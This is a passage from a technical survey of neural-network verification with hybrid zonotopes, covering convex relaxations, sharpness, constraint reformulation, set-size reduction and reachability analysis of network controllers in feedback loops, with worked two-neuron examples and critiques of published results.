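2. The algorithm cuts this segment at z₁ = 0, sets the first coordinate of the negative part to 0 and joins the parts. The result is a bent line from (0, -1) through (0, 0) to (1, 1). Its relaxation is the triangle with these three corners, which is the convex hull.
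3. For the second neuron, the algorithm cuts the bent line with the half-space z₂ ≥ 0. Only the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) remains, but the same cut through the relaxation leaves a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1/2, 0) and (1, 1).
4. On the part with z₂ ≤ 0, the algorithm sets the second coordinate to 0. The exact result is the point (0, 0), while the relaxation is the segment from (0, 0) to (1/2, 0). After the final union, the relaxation is still the triangle from step 3.

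The true outputs form only the diagonal, so the relaxation is not their convex hull and the theorem fails for this network. The point (1/2, 0) first appears at the second half-space cut. It is the midpoint of (0, -1) and (1, 1), which come from different pieces of the first union. The relaxation includes it because that union's binary factor can now be 0, halfway between its values for the two pieces.

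The proof of Theorem 2 misapplies the paper's Lemma 5, which correctly shows that relaxing the union of two constrained zonotopes gives their convex hull, as in step 2. The proof writes the reachable set as a union of N constrained zonotopes and applies the lemma N - 1 times, which would work if the algorithm built all the pieces before joining them. But the algorithm cuts a set that already contains a binary factor, and cutting the convex hull of that set can leave more than the convex hull of the cut set. The theorem does hold if the input set is a constrained zonotope and only one neuron is unstable, because no cut follows the union.

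Zhang and Xu note that relaxing a hybrid zonotope does not always give its convex hull, but they treat their reachable sets as an exception. A later version of the paper repeats the theorem with essentially the same proof. The method is still sound despite the error, because the relaxation contains every reachable point.

In both small examples, the relaxed union construction is tighter than the relaxed graph:

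| Method | Range of ReLU(x) - ReLU(x) | Range of ReLU(x + 1/2) - ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0 | [0, 0.5] |
| Relaxed union construction | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.75] |
| Relaxed graph | [-0.5, 0.5] | [-0.25, 0.75] |

The result of the union construction depends on the order in which it processes the neurons. If ReLU(x) comes before ReLU(x + 1/2), the range in the last column becomes [-0.25, 0.5].

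### Operations that preserve sharpness

Glunt and colleagues prove that affine maps and Cartesian products preserve sharpness. *Mixed-Integer MPC-Based Motion Planning Using Hybrid Zonotopes with Tight Relaxations* (2024) proves the same for Minkowski sums and shows that building a union of polytopes from their vertices gives a sharp set.

| Operation | Preserves sharpness? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
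| Affine map | Yes | The hull of the image is the image of the hull |
| Cartesian product | Yes | The hull of the product is the product of the hulls |
| Minkowski sum | Yes | The hull of the sum is the sum of the hulls |
| Half-space cut or generalized intersection | Not in general | The hull of the intersection can be smaller than the intersection of the hulls |
| Union | Depends on the formula | The formula must scale every factor with its set's selector |

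In the one-step union of Glunt and colleagues, all factors run from 0 to 1. Each set i has a selector δᵢ, and the selectors add up to 1. If set i has n factors, their sum is at most nδᵢ.

Glunt and colleagues state that this union is sharp whenever the original sets are. Their proof relies on a classical result by Balas, but that result limits each factor to δᵢ separately, which is stricter than limiting the sum. A small example, again not from a published source, shows the difference. Take the unit square, whose two factors are its coordinates, and the point (3, 0). With both selectors at 1/2, the factors of the square may add up to 1, so they can be 0 and 1. The relaxation then contains the point

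(0, 1) + (1/2)(3, 0) = (1.5, 1).

The convex hull only reaches a height of 0.75 there, so the union is not sharp.

The formula works for sets with a single factor, because the sum is then the factor itself, so the one-step union of the three line segments in the two-neuron example is sharp. It also works for sets built from vertices, because their own equations keep each factor below the selector. Glunt and colleagues illustrate their union with an example that joins sets of this kind.

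Robbins, Glunt and colleagues later distinguished between a sharp union and a "condensed" union, which has a smaller representation but does not always preserve sharpness. In an example with two modes and 15 time steps, the condensed union has 92 continuous generators, 30 binary generators and 75 equations, while the sharp union has 122, 30 and 105. The sharp union therefore uses two more continuous generators and two more equations per step. If each mode starts as a box with two generators, this is consistent with replacing one slack factor per set with one per generator, as Balas's condition requires.

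The older union formula of Bird and Jain has a similar problem, and Glunt and colleagues show a case in which it loses sharpness. With slack factors for every original factor, the relaxation should be the convex hull of the two relaxed sets, so sharp sets would stay sharp. The shortened version omits slack factors for factors with zero generators, which may explain the loss. For example, x = ξ₁ with ξ₁ + ξ₂ = 1 describes the interval [0, 1]. Its union with the point 0 is still [0, 1], but the relaxation under the shortened formula is [-1/2, 1].

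Making parts of a system sharp helps even if the set is no longer sharp after later intersections. For systems that switch between affine modes, Robbins and colleagues prove that if the graph of one time step is represented sharply, the relaxation at every later step is at least as tight as it would be with any other representation of that graph. In their two-mode example, the relaxation was still larger than the convex hull after five steps, because each step includes a generalized intersection.

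### Restoring sharpness by multiplying constraints

The reformulation-linearization technique (RLT), which Sherali and Adams developed for integer programming, can make any hybrid zonotope sharp. Glunt and colleagues were the first to apply it to hybrid zonotopes. It starts by rescaling all factors to run from 0 to 1, so that each binary factor β becomes δ = (1 + β)/2. The user chooses a level d between 1 and the number of binary factors n_b. The technique then has three steps:

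1. Multiply the constraints by products of up to d binary factors or their complements 1 - δ.
2. Replace every δ² with δ, which is correct when δ is 0 or 1.
3. Replace every remaining product with a new continuous factor, so that all constraints are linear again.

The empty intersection of {-1, 1} and {0} shows why this helps. Its equation β = 0 becomes δ = 1/2. Multiplying by δ gives δ² = δ/2, and replacing δ² with δ gives δ = δ/2, so δ must be 0. This contradicts δ = 1/2, so the new relaxation is also empty.

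Each higher level is at least as tight as the one before, and level n_b gives the convex hull. Level 1 is at least as tight as branching on any single binary factor. In the two-neuron example with fixed pre-activation bounds, branching first on one factor or the other gave the output ranges [0, 0.75] and [-0.25, 0.5]. The level-1 range must lie in both, so it is exactly [0, 0.5]. By the same argument, level 1 gives the exact diagonal for the two identical neurons.

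This precision makes the representation much larger. Starting from size (n_g, n_b, n_c), Glunt and colleagues give the following counts for level d, where C(n_b, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n_b binary factors:

continuous generators: 2^n_b (n_g + 1) + 2^(d+1) C(n_b, d) n_g - n_b - 1

equations: n_c (C(n_b, 0) + ... + C(n_b, d)) + 2^(d+1) C(n_b, d) n_g

The number of binary factors stays the same. At the full level, d = n_b, the reformulated set has 2^n_b (3n_g + 1) - n_b - 1 continuous generators and 2^n_b (2n_g + n_c) equations. This is roughly a separate copy of the factors and equations for each combination of binary values, including the infeasible ones, so the full RLT loses the compactness that made the hybrid zonotope attractive.

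Glunt and colleagues tested the technique on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons each. They trained it to approximate MATLAB's "peaks" function, a surface with several hills and valleys, on the square [-4, 4]² with outputs scaled to [0, 1]. They treated every input with an output of at least 0.5 as an obstacle and wanted a single convex polytope that a planner could avoid. Restricting the network's graph to outputs of at least 0.5 and projecting it onto the inputs gave a hybrid zonotope of size (83, 20, 71). Removing redundant factors and equations reduced it to (21, 5, 14).

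| Representation | Size | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the RLT | (21, 5, 14) | The whole input square |
| RLT with d = 1 | (1118, 5, 504) | 3.2% more area than the convex hull |
| RLT with d = 5 | (2042, 5, 1792) | Exactly the convex hull |

Without the RLT, the relaxation contains no information about where the obstacles are. Level 1 recovers nearly all of the missing precision with just over half the generators and less than a third of the equations of the full level. The initial reduction from 20 binary factors to 5 was essential, because the full RLT would need about 262 million continuous generators for the unreduced set.

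The formula probably overstates the number of generators at low levels, because it includes products of all the binary factors, while level 1 only uses products of at most two. If we count only the products and inequalities that level 1 needs, this example has about 600 continuous generators instead of 1,118, and about 540 equations. This count grows polynomially with the number of binary factors, but for an ACAS Xu network with 300 unstable neurons, level 1 would still need about two million continuous generators and nearly as many equations.

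No efficient method can make every hybrid zonotope sharp unless P = NP. The relaxation of a sharp set is empty exactly when the set is empty, so with such a method, a single LP could decide whether any hybrid zonotope is empty, which is an NP-complete problem.

### Stronger formulations for single neurons

Anderson and colleagues tighten one neuron at a time, which takes less computation. As in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, they relax each ReLU together with its weighted sum. In the example ReLU(x₁ + x₂ - 1.5), this adds the missing inequality h ≤ 0.5x₂.

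The standard way to make such a neuron ideal is to give it its own copy of all its inputs. For an ACAS Xu network, this raises the number of continuous variables from 305 to 13,055. Anderson and colleagues found an ideal formulation that needs no copies and only one binary variable per neuron. It has exponentially many inequalities, but a solver can start with a few of them, solve the LP, add an inequality that the solution violates, and repeat. Finding a violated inequality takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

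Anderson and colleagues report in a shorter version of the paper that adding inequalities in this way made a leading MILP solver seven times faster on smaller verification problems for networks that classify handwritten digits. On harder problems, a few rounds of added inequalities nearly matched the solver's own bounds in a small fraction of the time. A hybrid zonotope could store any selection of these inequalities, and each would add one slack factor and one equation.

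Combining ideal neurons does not necessarily give an ideal or even a sharp network. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that stronger formulations of single neurons usually make the problem for the whole network faster to solve. With two copies of ReLU(x), each neuron is already ideal, so Anderson and colleagues' inequalities would not remove any of the quadrilateral. Level 1 of the RLT removes part of it, because it multiplies the constraints of one neuron by the binary factor of the other.

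## Reducing the size of the representation and the tightness lost

The reformulation-linearization technique makes a hybrid zonotope tighter by adding generators and equations. A verifier that runs out of time or memory needs fewer of both. Some reductions lose no tightness because they delete only redundant parts of the matrices. Others enlarge the set, which keeps the verification sound but may prevent it from proving that a safe network is safe.

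### Reductions that leave the set unchanged

The simplest exact reduction merges parallel generators. For the two-neuron example, y = ReLU(x + 1/2) - ReLU(x), the plain zonotope encloses the pairs (x, y) with

x = ξ₁ and y = 0.3125 + 0.25ξ₁ + 0.1875ξ₂ - 0.25ξ₃.

Both ξ₂ and ξ₃ move the point straight up or down, so a single factor with the generator (0, 0.4375) can replace them. Their generators point in opposite directions, so one has to change sign before they are added.

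In a constrained or hybrid zonotope, the factors also appear in the equations. The 2022 method of Zhang and Xu therefore stacks each continuous generator on the same factor's column of the equation matrix, and merges two factors only if their stacked columns are parallel. Finding parallel columns takes little more than sorting them by direction. The exact graph of the two-neuron example has no parallel columns, so this step doesn't shrink it.

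A second exact reduction, from *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* (2020), removes one equation and one factor. It solves the equation for the factor and substitutes the result everywhere else. This loses only the factor's own limits of -1 and 1, so the set stays the same if the equation already keeps the factor within them.

This works once in the two-neuron graph, which has size (9, 2, 6). One of its equations links the first neuron to the input:

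0.75ξ₂ + 0.25ξ₃ = ξ₁.

The left side always lies between -1 and 1, so it can replace ξ₁, which reduces the size to (8, 2, 5). Loose pre-activation bounds can make such a substitution harder to justify. With u = 2 instead of 3/2 for this neuron, the link would become 0.25 + ξ₂ + 0.25ξ₃ = ξ₁, whose left side can reach 1.5. The substitution would then leave the set unchanged only because the second neuron's link also keeps x between -1 and 1.

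Binary factors can also be redundant. *Hybrid zonotopes* removes them using the binary tree that stores the feasible combinations. We can write these combinations as a table with one row per binary factor and one column per combination. If a row is constant, its neuron never changes state, so we can fix its factor. If a row is an affine combination of other rows, their factors determine its factor, which we can remove by substitution. Finding such rows by Gaussian elimination takes on the order of n_b²|T| operations, where |T| is the number of feasible combinations. For the 40-neuron network with 829 combinations, that is only about 1.3 million. Finding the combinations takes much more computation and can take longer than answering a single safety question, so this reduction is mainly useful for a set that will be reused.

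The table for the two-neuron example has the three columns (-1, -1), (1, -1) and (1, 1). Neither row determines the other, so both binary factors stay. Because the combination (-1, 1) is missing, β₂ ≤ β₁. Adding this inequality takes one slack factor and one equation. It does not tighten the convex relaxation, which still gives [-0.25, 0.75]. But it forces β₁ = 1 once the solver sets β₂ = 1, so the search for the largest output takes five LPs instead of seven.

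Tighter pre-activation bounds often shrink the representation more than any of these steps, because each neuron proved stable removes four continuous factors, one binary factor and three equations. Suppose that y feeds a third neuron, ReLU(y - 0.8). The plain zonotope gives only y ≤ 1, so this neuron looks unstable. Solving one LP over the constrained zonotope gives y ≤ 0.75, which proves that the neuron is always off. This bound is too loose to prove the same for ReLU(y - 0.6), and computing an exact bound requires an MILP.

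### Reductions that enlarge the set

Merging generators that are not parallel enlarges the set. A common rule replaces a group of generators with a box, which has one generator per coordinate. The length of each new generator is the sum of the absolute values of the group's entries in that coordinate. Applying the rule to all three generators of the plain zonotope above gives (1, 0) and (0, 0.6875). The range of y is still [-0.375, 1], but the area of the enclosure grows from 1.75 to 2.75, and the bounds on y no longer depend on x. At x = -1, the upper bound on y rises from 0.5 to 1.

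For constrained zonotopes, the box has to cover the longer columns, which include the equations. *Guaranteed methods based on constrained zonotopes for set-valued state estimation* states that a set in d dimensions can therefore lose at most n_g - (d + n_c) generators in this way. The same limit applies to the continuous generators of a hybrid zonotope. For the graph of a network with n inputs, m outputs and N unstable neurons, n_g = n + 4N and d + n_c = n + m + 3N, so at most N - m generators can be removed. The graph of an ACAS Xu network, with 5 outputs and all 300 neurons unstable, could lose at most 295 of its 1,205 continuous generators.

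Eliminating an equation uses the same substitution as before, but for a factor whose limits matter. The Hausdorff error, which is the largest distance from a point of the new set to the old set, depends on which factor is eliminated. In the square example, the triangle's equation is ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ξ₃ = -1, and ξ₃ has a zero generator. Eliminating ξ₃ gives back the whole square, whose farthest point from the triangle is (1, 1), at a distance of about 1.41. Eliminating ξ₁ instead gives a parallelogram with a corner at (-3, 1), at a distance of 2. The 2022 method of Zhang and Xu picks the equation and factor with the smallest Hausdorff error.

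The search is costly. According to *Guaranteed methods based on constrained zonotopes for set-valued state estimation*, eliminating k_c equations from a constrained zonotope takes on the order of

k_c(n_g + n_c)³ + k_c·d·n_g²

operations, even with an approximate Hausdorff error. For a set with the 1,205 generators and 900 equations of the ACAS Xu graph, the first term is about 9 billion per equation.

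The Hausdorff error also ignores what the verifier wants to prove. After the exact elimination of ξ₁, the two-neuron graph has size (8, 2, 5). Here are two ways to reduce it to (7, 2, 4):

- Eliminate ξ₄ with the equation ξ₂ - ξ₄ = β₁ - 1. The first neuron can then have a positive output when its binary factor is set to "off". The set gains points above the graph, and the output range grows to [0, 1].
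- Eliminate ξ₃ with the equation that links the two neurons, 0.5ξ₆ + 0.5ξ₇ = 0.75ξ₂ + 0.25ξ₃. The set gains the points between the graph and the line y = 0, and the output range is still exactly [0, 0.5].

Both reduced sets have a Hausdorff error of 0.5, but only the second can still be used to prove a requirement of y ≤ 0.6.

Dropping all the equations loses more tightness. *Hybrid zonotopes* proves that doing this and letting the binary factors vary continuously gives a plain zonotope that contains the original set. For the two-neuron graph, y = 0.25 + 0.75ξ₂ - 0.5ξ₆ then ranges over [-1, 1.5], the same range that interval arithmetic gives, because only the equations linked the neurons.

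Relaxing a binary factor takes no computation. Its column moves from the binary to the continuous generators, so n_b falls by one, n_g rises by one and n_c stays the same. The matrices don't shrink, but the solver has fewer combinations of binary values to search. Some of a relaxed ReLU's factors can then be removed without changing the relaxed set. For the first neuron, the relaxed equations only require ξ₂ ≤ β₁ ≤ ξ₃, and some β₁ satisfies this whenever ξ₂ ≤ ξ₃. One slack factor and one equation can enforce this inequality, so the neuron needs three factors and two equations instead of five factors and three equations.

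The 2022 method of Zhang and Xu combines three of these steps by relaxing binary factors, merging parallel generators and then eliminating equations. The printed pseudocode presumably contains a mistake, because it repeats the elimination step at least n_c times, which would always remove every equation. Zhang and Xu tested the method on one step of a four-state model of lateral vehicle dynamics with a two-layer ReLU controller, and measured the error by comparing the size of each set with that of the exact set.

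| Method | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hybrid zonotope | 0.062 s | 0 |
| Hybrid zonotope, relaxed and reduced | 0.079 s | 0.08 |
| Exact list of constrained zonotopes | 0.110 s | 0 |
| One constrained zonotope, with the triangle relaxation | 0.047 s | 0.20 |

The reduced version took longer than the exact one because it builds the exact set first and then simplifies it. The reduction could save time later, since queries on the reduced set need only LPs, but the test did not measure this.

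### Removing neurons before building the set

To avoid building the large set at all, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems With Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency*, reduce the network first. Their algorithm treats each layer in three steps:

1. It computes the exact range of every neuron, with two MILPs per neuron.
2. Another MILP sorts neurons with similar outputs into a fixed number of buckets. A bucket is an interval with a half-width of at most δ̄, and a neuron fits if its whole output range lies inside. The MILP puts as many neurons as it can into as few and as narrow buckets as possible.
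3. The algorithm deletes the neurons in the buckets. To the constants of the next layer, it adds an interval that covers everything the deleted neurons could have contributed.

The interval in the third step uses each neuron's own range, so the buckets only determine which neurons to delete. With δ̄ = 0, only neurons with a constant output can be deleted, such as those that are always off, and the reduction is exact.

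For other neurons, deletion is much coarser than the triangle relaxation because the interval does not depend on the neuron's input. In the two-neuron example with ReLU(x + 1/2) kept exact, replacing ReLU(x) with the triangle gives an output range of [-0.25, 0.5], while replacing it with the interval [0, 1] gives [-1, 1.5]. Deletion gives a smaller set, of size (6, 1, 3) compared with (8, 1, 5), but it is only suitable for neurons with a narrow range or small outgoing weights.

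The second parameter, γ, determines which of the remaining unstable neurons keep a binary factor. The method relaxes a neuron to its triangle if |l|/u or u/|l| is at most γ, so that its range lies mostly on one side of zero. Setting γ = 0 keeps all of these neurons exact, and setting γ = 1 relaxes them all. In the two-neuron example, the smaller ratio is 1/3 for ReLU(x + 1/2) and 1 for ReLU(x), so any γ with 1/3 ≤ γ < 1 relaxes only ReLU(x + 1/2).

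Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a four-state model of a ground robot with a 100-neuron controller. They computed the reachable sets over five time steps with γ = 0 and three values of δ̄, which they give as fractions of d, the largest range of any neuron in the layer.

| δ̄ | Neurons left at steps 1 to 5 | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not reported | 47.36 s |
| 0.04d | 4, 3, 7, 13, 9 | 62.78 s |
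| 0.06d | 1, 5, 5, 10, 11 | 70.15 s |

The reduction deleted at least 87 of the 100 neurons at every step, yet the analysis became slower. This contradicts the paper's general remark that a larger δ̄ reduces computation time, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. A likely reason is that the algorithm solves the MILPs for all the neurons in a layer before deleting any neurons, and must also solve the bucket problem. Deletion also adds error, which enlarges the set from one step to the next and can leave more neurons unstable.

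Zhang and colleagues compare tightness only by plotting the sets. The baselines in the first test are NNV, ReachLP and a version of ReachLP that divides the input set. They observe that the sets from NNV and ReachLP become more conservative with each step, while their own do not. In a second test, working backwards from a target set over two steps with γ = 0.1, their sets are tighter than those of BReachLP and ReBReachLP at the second step. They report neither volumes nor running times for any baseline.

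### Convolutional networks

The 2025 method of Zhang and Xu removes both kinds of MILP from the reduction. It computes the ranges with CROWN and replaces the buckets with a score for each neuron, which is the width of the neuron's output range multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights. The method deletes every neuron with a score of at most ρ. If it deletes k neurons in a layer, the intervals it adds to the next layer have a total width of at most kρ. Computing the scores takes one pass over the weight matrix.

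Zhang and Xu apply this to image classifiers by rewriting convolution and average pooling as ordinary layers with large weight matrices that are mostly zeros. They keep the exact representation of max pooling.

The experiments used two convolutional networks that classify handwritten digits, each tested on 1,000 random MNIST images. Every pixel with a brightness of at least d out of 255 could take any value from 0 to 255δ. The baseline was α-CROWN, which improves CROWN's linear bounds by optimising their slopes. The table shows the share of images for which each method proved robustness and the average time per image.

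| Network, d and δ | Proved, hybrid zonotope | Proved, α-CROWN | Time, hybrid zonotope | Time, α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 245 and 0.01 | 86.2% | 86.2% | 0.514 s | 0.259 s |
| Small, 230 and 0.015 | 80.9% | 80.9% | 0.706 s | 0.343 s |
| Small, 200 and 0.05 | 69.2% | 67.9% | 1.751 s | 0.592 s |
| Large, 245 and 0.01 | 86.5% | 86.5% | 0.809 s | 0.319 s |
| Large, 230 and 0.015 | 80.5% | 80.4% | 1.420 s | 0.412 s |
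| Large, 200 and 0.05 | 68.8% | 66.7% | 3.604 s | 0.655 s |

At the two smaller perturbations, the methods verify almost the same images. At the largest, the hybrid zonotope verifies 13 more images out of 1,000 on the small network and 21 more on the large one, but takes 3 and 5.5 times as long, respectively. α-β-CROWN, which adds branching to α-CROWN, could have used that extra time to split neurons, so it would have been a stronger baseline. Zhang and Xu don't state the values of ρ and γ, so the results don't show how many neurons they deleted or how many binary factors remained.

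They do give neuron counts for a larger network that classifies colour images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Every pixel in these images could change by up to δ.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 32,768 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 4,096 | 512 | 512 |
| Reduced, δ = 0.001 | 2,613 | 251 | 115 | 176 | 56 | 84 |
| Reduced, δ = 0.01 | 2,752 | 513 | 114 | 113 | 51 | 269 |

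Overall, the method deletes about 94–95% of the 62,464 neurons. The paper's claim of a 90% reduction in each layer is too strong, because 269 of the 512 neurons in the last layer remain at δ = 0.01. Reducing the network and building the set took 3.19 seconds on average. Zhang and Xu report no robustness rate for this network, so we don't know whether the sets were tight enough to prove robustness. More than 3,000 neurons remain at either δ, and if many of them are unstable and keep their binary factors, the final MILP could still be very hard to solve.

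### A limit on the number of binary factors

The parameter γ controls the number of binary factors only indirectly, because nobody knows in advance how many neurons will pass the test. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, let the user set a limit N_b directly. They compute bounds l and u for every neuron with CROWN and rank the unstable neurons by the area of their triangles, -lu/2. The N_b neurons with the largest areas keep their binary factors, and the others use the triangle instead. The ranking covers all layers at once, and all time steps for recurrent networks, while most earlier methods chose neurons layer by layer.

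A network with N unstable neurons adds 5N - N_b continuous generators, N_b binary generators and 3N equations. The neurons are ranked in advance, so each increase of N_b by one only replaces one more triangle with the exact ReLU graph inside it. The set therefore never grows as N_b increases, and it is exact when N_b = N. Loose bounds from CROWN can enlarge the triangles and distort the ranking.

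Zhang and Xu demonstrate the trade-off on two small recurrent networks. One has a single layer of 10 neurons and imitates a controlled double integrator. They plot its reachable set after five steps for five values of N_b, and the set shrinks as N_b grows. The other has layers of 4 and 8 neurons and imitates two carts joined by springs and their controller. By the fifth step it has 9 unstable neurons in total. The table compares the exact analysis with one limited to two binary factors. The sizes in the table come from the formula and exclude the initial set.

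| Limit N_b | Continuous generators | Binary generators | Equations | Combinations of binary values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (exact) | 36 | 9 | 27 | 512 |
| 2 | 43 | 2 | 27 | 4 |

With the smaller form of the relaxed ReLU, a limit of 2 would need only 29 continuous generators and 20 equations. In the plots, the exact sets lie inside the relaxed ones, as they must. Zhang and Xu report no volumes, running times or comparison with another ranking, so the experiments show that the limit works but not how much precision is lost or how much time is saved.

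### The two-neuron example with one binary factor

With a limit of N_b = 1, only one of the two neurons in the example can stay exact. ReLU(x) has bounds -1 and 1, which give a triangle of area 0.5. ReLU(x + 1/2) has bounds -1/2 and 3/2, which give an area of 0.375. ReLU(x) therefore ranks first and stays exact. The table compares this choice with the alternative and with the other representations of the network.

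| Representation | Size | Problem to solve for each bound | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain zonotope | (3, 0, 0) | None, closed formula | [-0.375, 1] |
| Constrained zonotope | (7, 0, 4) | LP | [-0.25, 0.75] |
| Partly relaxed, ReLU(x) exact | (8, 1, 5) | MILP with one binary variable | [0, 0.75] |
| Partly relaxed, ReLU(x + 1/2) exact | (8, 1, 5) | MILP with one binary variable | [-0.25, 0.5] |
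| Exact hybrid zonotope | (9, 2, 6) | MILP with two binary variables | [0, 0.5] |

The partly relaxed sizes use the smaller form of the relaxed ReLU. Without that form, both would be (10, 1, 6), which is one more continuous generator and one fewer binary generator than the exact set, with the same number of equations.

Keeping the ReLU chosen by the area ranking exact takes one binary factor and raises the lower bound on y from -0.25 to 0, which is enough to prove y ≥ 0. The upper bound stays at 0.75, the same as with no binary factor, which is too loose to prove y ≤ 0.6. Keeping ReLU(x + 1/2) exact instead would have proved y ≤ 0.6 with a set of the same size.

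The signs of the output weights explain the difference. Because y = h₁ - h₂ and all the slack lies along the triangles' upper edges, slack in the first neuron raises only the upper bound on y, and slack in the second lowers only the lower bound. The area of the triangle does not depend on these signs.

Nor does it depend on the size of the outgoing weights. The network

y = (1/2)ReLU(2x + 1) - ReLU(x)

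computes exactly the same function as before, but the first neuron now has bounds -1 and 3 and a triangle of area 1.5. The ranking would keep this neuron instead, although nothing about the network's behaviour has changed. The ratio in the 2024 method does not have this problem, because scaling a neuron multiplies l and u by the same number. Neither does the 2025 score, which includes the outgoing weights. That score, however, is 1.5 for ReLU(x + 1/2) and 1 for ReLU(x), so it treats ReLU(x) as the less important neuron, while the area ranking for the original weights treats it as the more important one.

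One could rank neurons for a specific requirement by estimating how much each triangle loosens the relevant bound. Zhang and Xu note that their method can use other scores, such as BaBSR and FSB, which were developed to choose the next neuron to split in branch and bound. But each requirement may then need its own set, whereas a set built without regard to the requirement can be used for many. In the two-neuron example, two sets with one binary factor each give the exact range, since one proves y ≥ 0 and the other proves y ≤ 0.5. Branching once and recomputing the bounds also gives the exact range.

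## Networks in feedback loops

A network that controls a physical system runs again and again, and each of its outputs changes its next input. In the simplest model, the controlled system (the plant) is linear, and its state changes at each time step according to

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bf(x(k)),

where f is the network and A and B are fixed matrices. Given a set R₀ of initial states, the forward reachable set Rₖ contains every state that the loop can reach after exactly k steps. The loop is safe for T steps if none of the sets R₁ to R_T intersects the unsafe set, and checking this with hybrid zonotopes takes T emptiness MILPs. These sets cover only the sampling times, so a continuous system could still pass through an unsafe state between two of them.

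### Keeping the state and the control together

One way to compute the next set is to take the Minkowski sum of the ranges of Ax and Bf(x). The result is sound, but Zhang and Xu noted in 2022 that it is conservative. It pairs every state with every control value, although the network assigns only one control value to each state.

The two-neuron example, f(x) = ReLU(x + 1/2) - ReLU(x), shows how much this matters over time. Let it control the plant

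x(k+1) = x(k) - f(x(k)),

starting anywhere in [-1, 1]. States below -1/2 stay where they are, because f is 0 there. States between -1/2 and 0 move to exactly -1/2, and states above 0 fall by 1/2.

| Step | Exact reachable set | Set from separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [-1, 1] | [-1, 1] |
| 1 | [-1, 0.5] | [-1.5, 1] |
| 2 | [-1, 0] | [-2, 1] |
| 3 | [-1, -0.5] | [-2.5, 1] |
| 4 | [-1, -0.5] | [-3, 1] |

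The exact set shrinks to a quarter of its original width, while the separate bounds grow at every step. The separate bounds allow x = 1 together with f = 0, so their upper end never falls, and their lower end drops by another 1/2 each time. A verifier using these bounds could not prove that the state ever falls below 0.9.

The network's graph F, the set of pairs (x, f(x)), keeps the link. Ortiz and colleagues intersect it with the current set and then apply the plant's equation:

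Rₖ₊₁ = [A B](F ∩_[I 0] Rₖ).

The matrix [I 0] picks out the state from each pair, so the intersection keeps the pairs whose state lies in Rₖ. The matrix [A B] then turns each pair into the next state. Both operations are exact, so Rₖ₊₁ is exact if Rₖ is. The domain of F must contain Rₖ, because the intersection drops any states outside that domain. Siefert and colleagues check this condition at every step.

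### Growth over time

For a network with n inputs and N neurons, all encoded as unstable, F has size (n + 4N, N, 3N). Every step adds this size to that of the current set, plus n equations for the intersection. Starting from a set of size (n_g, n_b, n_c), the set after k steps has size

(n_g + k(n + 4N), n_b + kN, n_c + k(n + 3N)).

Ortiz and colleagues' version again leaves out the n generators of the input box. The representation grows linearly with time, but the number of conceivable combinations of binary values grows by a factor of 2^N per step.

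The number of binary factors grows linearly with the number of steps only if the graph is used. If all N neurons are unstable at every step, the graph needs kN binary factors after k steps, while the union construction that Zhang and Xu used in 2022 needs 2^(kN) - 1.

In the example above, the set after three steps has size (28, 6, 21). Of its 64 combinations of binary values, 15 are feasible, and four of these are enough to describe the whole set. The four correspond to starting in [-1, -1/2], [-1/2, 0], [0, 1/2] or [1/2, 1]. The other 11 are feasible only because some trajectories land exactly on -1/2 or 0, where a neuron switches.

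The number of binary factors can stop growing if the loop reaches states where every neuron is stable. Reusing the same graph adds two binary factors at every step. If the verifier instead recomputes the pre-activation bounds for each new set, the first two steps still add two each, but the third adds only one, because the state then lies in [-1, 0] and ReLU(x) is stable. From the fourth step on, both neurons are always off, so the total stays at five. However, the verifier has to compute new bounds and build a new graph from them at every step.

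### The double-integrator test

Ortiz and colleagues tested their method on a double integrator with a sampling time of one second:

position(k+1) = position(k) + velocity(k) + 0.5u(k),

velocity(k+1) = velocity(k) + u(k).

The controller is a network with hidden layers of 8 and 4 neurons. Ortiz and colleagues trained it on 10,201 examples from a model predictive controller, which chooses each control value by optimising the system's behaviour over the next ten steps. The initial positions lie between 2.5 and 3, and the initial velocities between -0.25 and 0.25. The goal is to bring both position and velocity within 0.25 of zero after five steps.

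With 12 neurons and five steps, the reachable set has 60 binary factors and therefore 2^60, or about 10^18, combinations of their values, of which only 8 are feasible. The controller has 32 affine pieces, which would allow about 34 million sequences of five pieces, so the small initial set and the plant's dynamics rule out nearly all of those too.

Each feasible combination is a sequence of five affine control laws. To see which initial states follow which sequence, Ortiz and colleagues put the states of all the time steps into one long vector. This needs no new factors, because the set for step 5 already contains the factors of every earlier step. Their formula gives 570 equations for this vector, but it includes the equations of earlier steps repeatedly, and 190 are enough without the duplicates. Plotting only the initial state then shows which regions of the starting square follow each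 sequence.

In the plot, the final set lies inside the goal. Ortiz and colleagues note that a containment MILP could confirm this rigorously, but they don't report the result of one. Because the goal is a box, it would be enough to solve four MILPs, for the largest and smallest position and velocity. The test shows that the number of feasible combinations can be small, but not how quickly a solver finds them, because Ortiz and colleagues give no running times.

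### Backward reachable sets

A backward reachable set contains the states from which the loop enters a given target set. These are the states to avoid if the target is unsafe, or the states from which the controller succeeds if the target is a goal.

The same graph gives both directions. For one step back from a target T, the formula is

P₁(T) = [I 0](F ∩_[A B] T).

The intersection now keeps the pairs (x, u) whose next state Ax + Bu lies in T, and the final map keeps only x. The plant matrix A does not have to be invertible. Using P₁(T) as the target gives the states that reach T in two steps, and so on.

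In the two-neuron loop with target [-0.6, -0.4], the states that reach the target in one step form the interval [-0.6, 0.1], because all states between -1/2 and 0 move to -1/2. The interval grows to [-0.6, 0.6] for two steps and to [-0.6, 1] for three, where it reaches the edge of the domain.

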